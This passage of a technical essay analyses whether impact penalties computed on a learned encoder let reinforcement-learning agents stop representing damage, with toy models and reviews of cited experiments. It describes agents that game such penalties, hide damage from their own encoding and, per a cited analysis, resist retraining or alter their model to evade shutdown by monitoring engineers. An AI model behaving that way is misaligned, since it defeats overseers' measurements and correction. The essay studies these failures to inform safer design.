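⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0, ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1, and ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every earlier entry i

Without constraints, the slowest possible function is a constant. The constraints rule that out. Like whitening, they also stop the encoder from shrinking its entries or making them all copies of the slowest entry.

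A penalty on change in the encoding gives the encoder an objective like that of slow feature analysis, but usually without the constraints. Adding them would prevent collapse, but wouldn't necessarily keep the vase in the encoding, because slow feature analysis compares each moment with the next, while an impact penalty compares the current state with the baseline state.

In an invented example, a robot spends 100 steps pacing across the middle of a room, taking 25 steps per cycle, and breaks a vase halfway through. One entry of the encoding records the vase and another records the robot's position as a sine wave, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The vase entry changes once, from +1 to −1, so its average squared change per step is 4/100, or 0.04. The position entry's average is about 0.063. Slow feature analysis would rank the vase entry ahead of the position entry, because a permanent change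 happens only once.

Suppose the penalty's baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had stood still in the middle of the room. The vase entry differs from its baseline value by 2 during half the run, so its average squared difference is 2. The average for the position entry is 1. Both entries satisfy the variance constraint, but if the encoder can keep only one, the penalty is lower when it drops the vase entry. Slow feature analysis favours the vase entry because its change is permanent, but that permanence also makes the entry add more to this penalty.

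### Removing one feature and keeping the rest

A robot with a constant encoder would bump into walls, and its designers would notice. They would find it harder to notice an encoder that stopped representing the vase but kept everything needed for navigation. Work on adversarial feature removal is relevant to whether training can produce such an encoder, because researchers in that area try to make an encoder lose one chosen attribute while it keeps doing its task.

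The standard method comes from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016), Ganin and colleagues attach two networks to one encoder. One performs the task, such as recognizing a digit, and the other, the adversary, is trained to predict from the encoding which collection the image came from. The adversary's gradient is reversed in sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder's updates hinder the adversary instead of helping it. The encoder should end up with features that are useful for recognizing digits and uninformative about the collection.

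In one of their tests, the labelled images were MNIST digits and the new ones were digits blended into colour photographs. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the new digits from about 52% to about 77%, while a network trained on labelled examples of them reached about 96%. The pressure on the encoder therefore helped, but these accuracies don't measure how much information about the collection was left.

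In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders of social media posts for tasks such as predicting sentiment, against an adversary trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age group. The two values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to about that level during training. But when they then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on its output for the same data, the classifier recovered the attribute several percentage points more often than chance. Accuracy on the main task changed by only a few points. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to make an encoding independent of a sensitive attribute.

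Later work has not made removal dependable. *Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel and colleagues, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to find the attribute and deletes the direction it uses. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a formula that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting the attribute while changing the encoding as little as possible. Neither method is guaranteed to stop nonlinear classifiers. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that both adversarial training and the repeated deletion of directions can leave some of the attribute in the encoding and, at worst, destroy the features the task needs.

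These results are less reassuring for the vase than they sound, because an impact penalty should be much easier to satisfy than an adversary. An adversary is a network that keeps learning, so when the encoder hides the attribute in one place, the adversary can learn to detect it in another. The penalty uses a fixed formula. If traces of an attribute survive training against an adversary, traces of the vase will probably survive training with a penalty too, as they did in the toy model when w was small.

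### Where a robot differs

None of these encoders affects which inputs it receives next. Deep SVDD trains on a fixed set of images, so it can reduce the distances only by changing the network. A robot can also reduce them by taking the detour. Collapse in anomaly detection is therefore weak evidence about how often a robot's encoder would fail.

Deep SVDD also has no other task, so nothing in its loss favours keeping any feature. A robot's reward depends on features such as walls and its own position, so training favours keeping those even though the penalty also registers the robot's movements. Complete collapse is therefore less likely in a robot than in Deep SVDD. The adversarial experiments are closer to the robot's case, because a task loss favoured keeping some features while another loss favoured removing one of them. But the experimenters chose that attribute and built a network to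 detect it.

In another respect, the problem is milder in anomaly detection than with an impact penalty. In its basic form, Deep SVDD trains only on normal examples, so no gradient directly teaches the network to bring anomalies closer to the centre. A detector that has learned to ignore the differences between normal images may still respond to something it has never seen. By contrast, if a robot keeps breaking vases during training, the impact penalty directly affects how the encoder represents them.

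## When the penalty reaches the agent only as reward

When a program only subtracts the penalty from the reward as a plain number, the gradient has no measurement term, so no update changes the encoder specifically to reduce the measured penalty. But other losses still update the encoder, and the penalty changes the numbers in those losses.

### Which losses update a shared encoder

Many agents consist of an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The two often work from one shared encoder. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, the policy loss makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The value loss is the average of

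(V(E(o)) − G)²

over the observations o. V(E(o)) is the critic's prediction, and G is its target, an estimate of future reward that the program builds from the rewards the agent received and the critic's own predictions. The penalty enters both losses as part of the reward, and both treat it as a constant.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut, breaks the vase and loses 5. The policy loss makes the shortcut less likely. Its gradient also passes into the encoder, but only promotes changes that alter the robot's choice of route. The value loss promotes changes that help the critic predict the 5. A different encoder might have produced a penalty of 1, but neither gradient includes the encoder's effect on the size of the penalty.

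Auxiliary losses can differ in whether they favour keeping a feature in the encoding. *CRC-RL* (Jain, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent without an impact penalty whose actor and critic share an encoder. The encoder receives gradients from the actor-critic losses and from three auxiliary losses. One of these, a reconstruction loss, favours keeping a vase because the decoder has to redraw it. Another, the consistency loss, trains the encoding of a randomly cropped image to predict the encoding of the original. If the crop cuts off a vase at the edge of the image, omitting the vase from the encoding reduces this loss. Designers therefore have to check each auxiliary loss separately.

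### Penalties measured outside the encoder

An externally defined penalty for breaking a vase is the same whatever the encoder does. As long as the policy stays the same, the critic has a fixed quantity to predict, and the value loss favours keeping the features that predict it.

For example, suppose a broken vase incurs a penalty of 1 at every step from then on, and the discount factor is 0.97. The discounted sum of future penalties is then 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33. If the vase is broken in half of the observations and the encoder doesn't distinguish the two cases, the critic's best prediction is the midpoint, which is off by about 17 every time. The squared error is about 278, and doubling λ quadruples it. Raising λ therefore strengthens the incentive to keep the vase in the encoding, whereas it had the opposite effect when the gradient passed through the penalty.

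However, the value loss doesn't specifically require a vase feature. If the robot always breaks the vase on its tenth step, the critic can predict the penalty from the robot's position. The encoder may then omit the vase, even though the robot still receives the penalty for breaking it.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes PPO agents trained with a penalty of this kind. SafeLife levels are grids of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, which earn it nothing. The penalty is λ for every cell that differs from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals, and the agent gets λ back if it restores a cell. The program computes the penalty directly from the board. Wainwright and Eckersley measured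 the damage separately, by comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been without the agent.

The figures below are for levels where nothing else moves. Each is a share of the maximum possible, averaged over 100 levels played ten times each.

| λ | Creation: task completed | Creation: damage | Removal: task completed | Removal: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
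| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

As λ rises, damage mostly falls and so does performance. The figures vary a lot between levels, but the pattern fits an agent that can lower its penalty only by behaving differently. An excessive λ is again easy to notice, because the agent stops finishing its task. *RLVP* (2026) combines verifiable penalties with a reward for the outcome. In the extreme case, where the penalty was the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run.

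An externally defined penalty can still penalise the wrong thing. Some SafeLife levels contain spawners, which keep creating new living cells at random. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for these cells too. In the removal task with spawners, a λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of these random patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy the spawners. When the only task was to reach the exit past moving patterns, a λ of 0.1 cut the share of successful runs from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage. These failures come from the choice of baseline state, so they would occur even with a perfect encoder.

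### Penalties on named variables

In *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025), designers name the variables that the penalty measures. The agent learns a set of skills, or reusable behaviours, before it has a task. Each skill targets one variable, such as the amount of some resource the agent has collected. The agent gets a reward for controlling that variable and a penalty for any difference between the first and last values of the others. The program divides each difference by the variable's range, so that no variable dominates just because its values are large.

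In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent has to collect treasure from a patch of mud and reach a corner while leaving fewer than five muddy cells behind. Only agents with these focused skills succeeded, and even they failed when λ was zero. In another grid world, the agent has to gather resources without trampling plants. The researchers also trained agents there on a reward that ignored the plants. Agents with focused skills still tended to avoid trampling the plants, because the skills they were using already avoided it.

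This is good evidence that a penalty on the right variables can reduce side effects, but it doesn't show how an encoder would change. The agents had no encoder because they used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action. A robot with a camera also wouldn't start with a variable for each plant.

The comparison method in these experiments, DUSDi, penalises the information a skill gives about the variables it is not supposed to control. Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate a gap in this penalty with a robot arm next to a cup of coffee. If every skill for moving the gripper knocks the cup over, the state of the cup gives no information about which skill the robot used, and the penalty can be zero. In their grid worlds, DUSDi skills did trample plants. A penalty that only compares the agent's behaviours with one another can therefore miss damage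 even when nobody has tampered with the encoding.

Designers who can't write down the variables may want to train a network to recognise damage. *RLVP* warns that a learned judge of compliance "simply moves the gaming problem into the judge itself". The agent may find damage that the judge fails to detect. But if the judge is separate from the agent's encoder, changing the encoder doesn't change the judge's output, so the judge is still an externally defined penalty in the sense used here.

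### Penalties computed from the same encoder

If the penalty is a distance between encodings, the critic's target changes whenever the encoder does. With a constant encoder the distance is always zero, so the critic can predict the penalty perfectly. We know of no experiment that tests whether training tends toward this solution or only permits it, but we can partly answer the question with a small model.

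The vase entry is again w for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one. The critic multiplies it by v to predict how much a broken vase will add to future penalties. Call the correct answer T. For an externally defined penalty, T is a fixed amount K. For a squared distance between encodings it is Kw², but the program treats it as a constant during each round of updates. With a small charge on large weights, each round minimises

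½(T − vw)² + (μ/2)(v² + w²)

The minimum has v = w and w² = T − μ if T is above μ. Otherwise both are zero.

With K = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, w² settles at 0.4 under the externally defined penalty. Under the encoder-defined penalty, w² starts at 1 and falls to 0.4 in the first round. The penalty for the broken vase is now smaller, so the new target is only 0.2, and w² falls to 0.1. The next target is 0.05, which is too small to justify any weight, so the vase entry disappears even though no gradient passed through the penalty.

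The vase disappeared from the encoding because the penalty on weight size shrank w. In each round, the value loss favoured keeping enough of the vase to predict the current impact penalty. But as w shrank, the impact penalty shrank too, which weakened the value loss's resistance to further shrinkage. Training can therefore drift to the constant encoder, although the value loss does not push it there. Once w is zero, the value loss provides no incentive to restore the vase.

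A larger λ raises K, and once K exceeds 1 the model gains a tipping point at w² = μ/(K − 1), which is 0.1 when K = 2. The entry still shrinks to zero if w² starts below this point, but above it the entry and the penalty increase each other every round. A designer would then see the measured penalty climb although the robot was breaking no more vases. In a real agent, normalisation or a competing loss would probably stop this growth. But the model at least suggests that a larger λ doesn't have the same harmful effect here as it does when the gradient passes through the penalty.

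K also depends on what the robot does. A robot that never breaks vases gives the critic no difference to predict, so the vase entry may fade through disuse under either kind of penalty. The important difference appears if the robot later starts breaking vases again. An externally defined penalty immediately applies in full, which makes the critic's predictions wrong and gives training an error to correct by restoring the vase entry. If the penalty is computed from the faded encoding, it is almost zero. I think this is the best argument for measuring the penalty outside the encoder, because we can't rely on any encoder never to forget anything.

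### What actors and critics keep

The argument so far relies on the value loss to keep the vase in a shared encoder. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what each part of an agent keeps when it has an encoder to itself. They trained agents with PPO and two related methods on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many generated levels, once with a shared encoder and once with separate ones. They then estimated how much each encoding revealed about four things. For PPO, the changes relative to the shared encoder were:

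| What the encoding reveals | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations directly follow each other | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only enough information to accept or reject the current part, so its most compact encoding has two values. The critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are still to come. An encoding that holds only the number of remaining parts can't distinguish a good part from a defective one, and an actor limited to it would do best by rejecting everything. Garcin and colleagues conclude that one shared encoder generally can't be optimal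 for both. In their tests, an agent with separate encoders outperformed one with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters.

None of these agents had an impact penalty, but the reasoning from the assembly line also applies to the vase. Once the robot has passed the vase, its next action is the same whether the vase is whole or broken. The actor's most compact encoding merges the two cases, so a distance between them computed on that encoding would be zero. The critic benefits from distinguishing them as long as they lead to different future penalties. If designers separate the encoders and compute the penalty on the actor's, they are using the one that benefits less from recording past damage. The 96% fall in the table may also support this, since lasting changes such as a broken vase help to link one observation to the next. I think this is weak evidence, though, because the level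 also stays the same from one observation to the next, and the actor's encoder lost only 20% of its information about the level.

Sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee that the critic influences it much, either. In the shared version of phasic policy gradient, one of the methods Garcin and colleagues tested, a stop-gradient keeps the value loss from reaching the encoder during ordinary updates. The critic shapes the encoder only in a separate, periodic phase. An engineer who relies on the value loss to protect the vase entry would have to check whether and when that loss reaches the encoder.

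The critic can also affect an encoder that it doesn't update. With separate encoders, the actor's encoding held 37% more information about future reward, although no value loss reached it. Garcin and colleagues traced this increase to data collection. The critic's predictions influence the policy, which then visited situations whose observations contained more of this information. The actor's encoder extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. A penalty that enters only through the reward can therefore still change which vases, whole or broken, appear in an encoder's training data.

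MICo, one of the auxiliary losses in the study, would be a poor match for an encoder-defined penalty. It arranges the encodings so that the distance between two states reflects the difference in their future reward. If a broken vase doesn't affect the task, the only difference in future reward is the penalty, which is itself computed from the distance. Suppose that difference is half the current distance. The loss then pulls the two encodings together until the distance has halved, the penalty shrinks with it, and the next round pulls them closer still. In this case training does move the distance toward zero, even with no regularization of the weights and no gradient through the penalty.

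### Rewards computed from beliefs

A changing encoder can also cause problems without losing any information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses belief-based rewards, which Hibbard proposed in 2012 to address agents that fool their own sensors, for example by taping a picture of a diamond over the camera lens. Hibbard suggested computing the reward from the agent's belief state, the internal summary it uses to predict what it will observe next. An agent that knows about the picture doesn't expect to find a diamond, so it gets no reward for taping it there.

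The reward function then depends on how the predictive model encodes its beliefs. In the vase example, the robot's model might encode 90% confidence that the vase is whole as (0.9, 0.1), then as (0.1, 0.9) after more training. The model is just as accurate, but a fixed reward function that rewards a high first entry now rewards broken vases. Everitt and colleagues note that either tampering by the agent or further training can cause such a change.

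A distance between two encodings is safer here if both come from the current encoder, because swapping the entries of both doesn't change the distance. But a program may save time by encoding the starting state once and storing the result. After the swap, the squared distance between the stored encoding (0.9, 0.1) and the new one (0.1, 0.9) is 1.28, so the robot receives a penalty even though nobody has touched the vase.

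Everitt and colleagues then ask whether an agent would want to change its own predictive model. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event would increase the reward it observes. Two of their results concern belief-based rewards:

- Claim 8 is about an agent that takes into account that its future self will choose actions using a different model. Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model it has now. A robot of this kind might resist retraining, including retraining that would improve its view of vases.
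- Claim 9 is about an agent that plans as if its current model will make all its future choices. Such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model at all.

Claim 9 holds because of how the algorithm chooses a policy. For each possible policy, the agent predicts its future belief states with its current model and scores them with its current reward function, then picks the policy with the highest total. Suppose the robot considers blanking the vase entry and then taking the shortcut. The current model still predicts a broken vase, and the current reward function still subtracts the full penalty, so blanking the entry doesn't raise the plan's total.

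Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption is easy to violate by accident. If engineers monitor the measured penalty and switch the robot off when it gets too high, the model also affects the world through the engineers, so the robot may have a reason to change the model.

Even when Claim 9 holds, the reward function has to interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues think correct interpretation is achievable in principle, because the relationship between states and beliefs stays stable if the agent leaves its model alone. But they acknowledge that further training can also change that relationship, so stability requires more than an agent that doesn't want to interfere. The beliefs must also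 include information about the damage. Training a model to predict future observations doesn't encourage it to record a broken vase in a room that the robot will never see again.

### An agent's plan and an optimiser's update

Everitt and colleagues' claims are about what an agent would choose to do, and a gradient update isn't one of the agent's actions. In the model above, the vase entry vanished because of a penalty on weights and a shrinking target, and the robot didn't need to know it had an encoder. Claim 9 rules out a motive, so it doesn't apply to a change that happens without one.

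An agent could also plan to influence the encoder through its training data. A robot that understood its own training might turn its camera away from broken vases so that the encoder never learned to represent them. A stop-gradient on the penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the robot would be changing the data and the training updates would be ordinary. An engineer therefore has to examine the agent's planning and the training updates separately.

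Trial and error could in principle produce the same behaviour without any understanding, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how much causal reasoning an agent would need. PPO makes this unlikely. It keeps the encoder fixed while collecting a batch of experience and updates the parameters afterwards, so the rewards in the batch don't yet reflect any effect the robot's actions have on the encoder. Only the critic's prediction at the end of the batch could reward the robot for lower penalties later on. At a discount of 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 5% of an immediate one. A robot that kept learning while it worked, and whose objective gave real weight to rewards many updates ahead, would have much more opportunity to learn that looking away from broken vases lowers its later penalties.

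## Agents whose model and policy share one objective

PPO treats the reward as a fixed number, so no gradient passes from the reward back to whatever produced it. Some other methods use a return-based objective to update the agent's environment model or encoder along with its policy. None of the agents trained this way has an impact penalty, but they are the closest working examples of joint training in which an agent may come to predict or encode its surroundings differently because the change raises its score.

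These methods address objective mismatch. An agent with a predictive model usually trains the model to be accurate, then trains its policy on transitions (steps from one state to the next) that the model generates. A more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy, because its remaining errors may fall where the policy can exploit them. If the model and policy train on one objective, an update to either should also help the other.

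### Optimistic dynamics

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on the same augmented reward:

r̃(s, a, s′) = (1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)] − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

Here s′ is the next state, p is its probability in the real environment and q is its probability in the learned model. The original reward r must be positive, and the last term is a constant. The middle term is negative when the model makes a transition more likely than it really is. The policy and the model are both trained to maximise the discounted total of r̃ over runs that the model generates.

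Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this total never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, for any model and policy. The proof rewrites the true expected return as an average over the model's runs, each weighted by p/q, and then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. A high score on the objective therefore guarantees a high expected return in the real environment.

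The model that maximises this objective is generally not the accurate one. If p(τ) is the real probability of a run τ and R(τ) is its return, the best model gives each run the probability

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′)

where the sum covers all possible runs. In other words, it reweights the true runs by their return. Eysenbach and colleagues state this for the objective above, although their proof covers a tighter version that also learns how much weight to give each time step.

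In an invented example, a robot squeezes past a shelf, and half the time the vase on it falls and breaks. Including an externally defined penalty, the return R is 9 if the vase stays up and 1 if it falls, so the true average is 5. For a single step without discounting, the objective is the average of log R + log(p/q) over the model's predictions. The last column converts that average back into a return.

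| Model's probability that the vase falls | Average return in the model, original reward | Return according to the augmented objective |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | 5 | 3 |
| 10% (reweighted by return) | 8.2 | 5 |
| 0% | 9 | 4.5 |

The reweighted model does best, and its augmented score corresponds exactly to the true return. But it underestimates the chance of a broken vase by a factor of five. If the designers paired this model with the original reward, they would expect a return of 8.2 and get 5, so the bound holds only with the augmented reward.

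Here the model underestimates damage because damage lowers the return, which is close to the failure that an impact penalty might cause. But the p/q term penalizes the model for predictions that are too optimistic. An impact penalty of the form d(E(s), E(b)) has no such term. It doesn't compare the encoding with the environment, so an encoder can lower the penalty by leaving out the vase without incurring any other penalty.

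### The classifier that checks the model

The agent doesn't know the real probability p, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. They start from a real state and action and show the classifier either the next state that really followed or one that the model generated. The classifier learns to output C, the probability that the transition is real. If it is as accurate as possible, then

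log [C / (1 − C)] = log(p/q)

In the shelf example, the reweighted model gives the vase a 90% chance of staying upright, but the real chance is 50%. A perfect classifier would output a C of about 0.36 for that transition, which subtracts about 0.59 from the reward. If the classifier can't distinguish real transitions from generated ones and always outputs 0.5, the correction is zero. The model that maximizes the objective then predicts that the vase never falls. The predicted return is 9, but the robot still averages 5. The guarantee therefore requires an accurate classifier as well as the augmented reward.

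In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether the correction can make up for a model that lacks detail. They used a 15×15 gridworld and made the model predict the same movements for every state within a 3×3 block, so it couldn't represent obstacles accurately. With the classifier term, the policy avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. Without it, the policy tried to go through a wall and failed. They calculated the classifier from the true and learned dynamics instead of training it, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would learn a classifier this good.

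The result is relevant to an encoder that gives whole and broken vases the same encoding. A classifier that receives the original states could detect the difference that the encoder loses, but one that receives only the encodings could not.

### Noise that points toward the goal

Eysenbach and colleagues looked for optimistic dynamics in a 10×10 gridworld with obstacles. Half the time, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one. The agent received a reward of 10 at the goal and 0.001 per step elsewhere. In the learned model, the random moves tended to point toward the goal, although in the real environment they were equally likely in every direction. The agent learned this task faster than one that used Q-learning with the correct model.

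This experiment used a model calculated from the true dynamics and the agent's learned values. The result confirms what the best model looks like, but doesn't show that gradient updates produce it.

In Pusher, a simulated task with a robot arm and a puck, the learned neural network model showed the puck moving toward the gripper before the gripper had touched it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping than it really was. Both environments are deterministic, so each action has only one real outcome, and an ideal version of the method would learn the true dynamics exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the optimism to the network's limited capacity, which makes a deterministic environment look random. A robot's model of a cluttered room would also have limited capacity.

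These agents used a simplified version of the method. In preliminary tests, adding the classifier term to the policy's reward hurt performance, probably because it discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the original reward but kept the term in the model's objective. The bound no longer applied. The puck still moved by itself in a model that was penalized for unrealistic predictions. They show these effects in pictures but don't measure their size or frequency.

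The simplified method performed about as well as a standard model-based agent on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. An agent can therefore earn a high return even if its model predicts impossible movements. The model's optimism may even help. Eysenbach and colleagues moved the goal in the gridworld and reused the old model. This made little difference on two new tasks, but on a third, Q-learning succeeded only with the old model. However, the agents were always judged on reaching goals, and nobody checked whether the models underestimated damage.

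More recent methods handle the bias differently. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a loss that shifts imagined transitions toward higher reward, with a time-dependent weight α(t). In small environments with finitely many states, the method provably reaches an optimal policy in the long run if α(t) shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t. The optimism then encourages exploration early and fades later. In the shelf example, such a model would eventually return to predicting a broken vase half the time.

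*DRILL* (2026) trains a model that robot policies use to practise on imagined runs. It updates the policy on those runs, then adjusts the model to increase the updated policy's return. Across five simulators, this made the robots more successful, even though the model's images had larger pixel errors. One version measures the updated policy's return in a simulator, so the model can't improve its score just by predicting a high reward. But if breaking a vase doesn't affect the return, this objective doesn't train the model to predict the broken vase correctly.

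### An encoder trained to raise predicted reward

Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-Based RL*, extend the shared objective to the encoder. Their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), has an encoder e that turns a state s into an encoding z, a model m that predicts the next encoding, and a policy π that acts on the encoding. Leaving out discounting, as their code does, the encoder and the model train to maximise

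Σᵢ [r̂(zᵢ, aᵢ) − KL(m(· | zᵢ, aᵢ) ‖ e′(· | sᵢ₊₁))] + Q(z_K, π(z_K))

The sum covers K steps of stored experience, with K = 3 in the main experiments. The first term, r̂, is the predicted reward at each step, and the last, Q, is the predicted value of everything that follows. The consistency term in the middle is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. It compares the model's prediction of the next encoding with the encoding of the actual next state.

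The actions in this update come from stored experience, so the update can't change what the agent did. It can raise r̂ and Q only by changing the encodings or the model's predictions of them. This is the measurement term of the gradient again, with predicted reward in place of a penalty.

However, ALM is an easier case than an impact penalty, because it also keeps training r̂ and Q on real rewards, with separate losses that don't update the encoder. Suppose whole vases bring a reward of 9 and broken ones 1, and the encoder merges them. If they are equally common, r̂ learns to predict 5 for both. The average prediction was also 5 before the merger, so merging them brings no lasting increase in predicted reward. Under a distance-based impact penalty, the same merger reduces the penalty for breaking a vase to zero, and it stays there.

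The consistency term uses a target encoder, e′, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way toward the current encoder, so it takes about 138 updates to close half of a fixed gap. The model therefore has a fairly steady target to predict, and Ghugare and colleagues found that this made learning more stable. The copy doesn't rule out collapse, though, because if the encoder became constant, the copy would eventually become constant too.

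### Removing one term at a time

On a simplified version of Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, ALM's average return was 5,306, while the most similar earlier method, which trains its encoding on reconstruction, scored about 500. ALM scored higher on four of the five tasks in that comparison. These results give engineers a reason to use joint training even if they know it could affect a penalty.

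Ghugare and colleagues then removed parts of the encoder's objective. The consistency term mattered most, since returns fell sharply without it. Removing the value term hardly changed returns. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that the value term may add nothing because it helps by encouraging exploration, and agents that overestimate future reward explore anyway.

The agent did about as well when the encoder received gradients from the return as when it didn't, which is evidence against assuming that such gradients always distort an encoder. But the experiment measured the return rather than the contents of the encoding, and an encoder could lose something like the vase without affecting a running robot's score.

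Ghugare and colleagues looked more directly at the encodings from the version without the consistency term, plotting only the first of 50 coordinates along one good HalfCheetah run. They call the encodings degenerate because different states had the same value. The remaining terms in the encoder's objective came from predicted return and evidently weren't enough to keep states distinct. It isn't clear whether these terms pushed the encodings together, perhaps toward values with a high predicted reward, or failed to keep them apart.

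A consistency term doesn't guarantee that an encoder keeps every feature either. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) describes two actions that lead from the same state to visibly different outcomes. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same encoding, a model can predict that encoding with zero error. Dropping a feature can even make prediction easier. In the shelf example, the model can't predict whether the vase will fall, and omitting the vase from the encoding removes that uncertainty.

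That paper's remedy is inverse prediction, which trains a second network to predict the action from the encodings before and after it. If the encoder merges the two outcomes, this network's best prediction is the average of the two actions. For equally common actions represented by 0 and 1, that gives a squared error of 0.25. The inverse loss can be lower if the encoder keeps the outcomes distinct. This might not protect the vase, though, because the network may be able to infer the action from the robot's new position alone.

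### Paying for information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, train the encoder, the model and the policy on a reward that includes a charge for information:

r̃ = r + κ [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

φ is the encoder, which gives each possible encoding z′ a probability after the agent observes the new state s′. m is the model's prediction of z′ from the previous encoding and the action, and κ is the cost per bit. The agent pays for information in the new encoding only to the extent that the model couldn't already predict it. The designers set a budget of bits, and training adjusts κ until the agent keeps to it.

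The agent can reduce its information penalty in two ways. The encoder can extract less from each observation, or the policy can favour states where the next encoding is easy to predict. Both happened in the experiments. In a driving simulation, agents with smaller budgets overtook fewer cars. When the simulation didn't allow overtaking, they left more distance to the car in front. The agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, so keeping its distance reduced the number of bits it used. In HalfCheetah, an agent without compression used all 50 coordinates of its encoding. With a budget of 10 bits per observation it used 10 coordinates, and with 0.3 bits it used 2.

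The compressed agents still behaved usefully. On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, the method achieved a return of 3,562. A recurrent network with an information penalty achieved 1,978, and two simpler methods achieved about 530. The compressed agents also performed better when observations were missing or when mass or friction changed. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents with few bits often achieve lower returns on the tasks they trained on.

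These results come closest to showing the two ways an agent could lower an encoder-defined impact penalty, by changing its behavior or by changing its encoding. A cost that depended on the encoding changed both. The designers wanted both changes in this case, but they measured them in different environments, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to lowering the cost.

Eysenbach and colleagues also derive the best encoder for a given model and policy. If we keep κ in the formula, the probability of encoding z for state s is proportional to

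m(z) · exp(Q(s, z) / κ)

where m(z) is the model's prediction and Q(s, z) is the future reward if the policy acts on z. The encoder thus starts from the prediction and shifts it toward encodings that lead to better actions.

To apply this to the vase, suppose there are two possible encodings, one that sends the robot on the detour and one that sends it on the shortcut. The model predicts each with probability one half. As before, the shortcut earns 10 and the detour 9, and an externally defined penalty subtracts 5 for a broken vase. The probability of the detour encoding is then:

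| Cost per bit κ | Vase on the shortcut | No vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 27% |
| 4 | 73% | 44% |

When the objective penalizes information heavily, the encoding depends less on whether there is a vase. The robot then breaks the vase 27% of the time instead of 2%, although the penalty for breaking it is the same. Once the robot has passed the vase, the best encoder follows the model's prediction. Like the compact actor's encoder that Garcin and colleagues describe, it does not need to record whether the vase broke.

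A different information charge can have the opposite effect on the encoder. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) also trains the policy and the encoder on one reward, but its additional term is

α log q(a | z, z′, a₋)

where q is a network that predicts the action a from the encodings before and after it and from the previous action a₋. The policy can raise this term by acting in regular patterns. The encoder can raise it by keeping evidence of what the agent did, which might include a broken vase. The direction of the pressure therefore depends on which quantity the formula charges for, and it isn't enough to know that the encoder shares the policy's objective.

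### Damage that the agent can predict

All these methods penalise model error or information, not damage. In Mismatched No More, a transition incurs no penalty if the model gives it the right probability. In Robust Predictable Control, an encoding incurs no penalty if the model predicted it from the action. A robot therefore avoids both penalties if it breaks the vase every time and its model predicts this, even though an impact penalty is supposed to penalise this kind of damage.

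In the driving experiments, the agent at first often crashed into other cars, so the researchers subtracted 50 from the reward for each crash. The information penalty evidently wasn't a substitute for penalizing the damage itself.

The experiments support part of the argument about impact penalties by showing that a shared objective can produce a model that predicts good outcomes too often, and that penalizing the encoding can change both the encoding and the agent's behaviour. They did not test whether a penalty for damage, computed on the encoding, would make the encoder stop representing the damage while the agent kept causing it.

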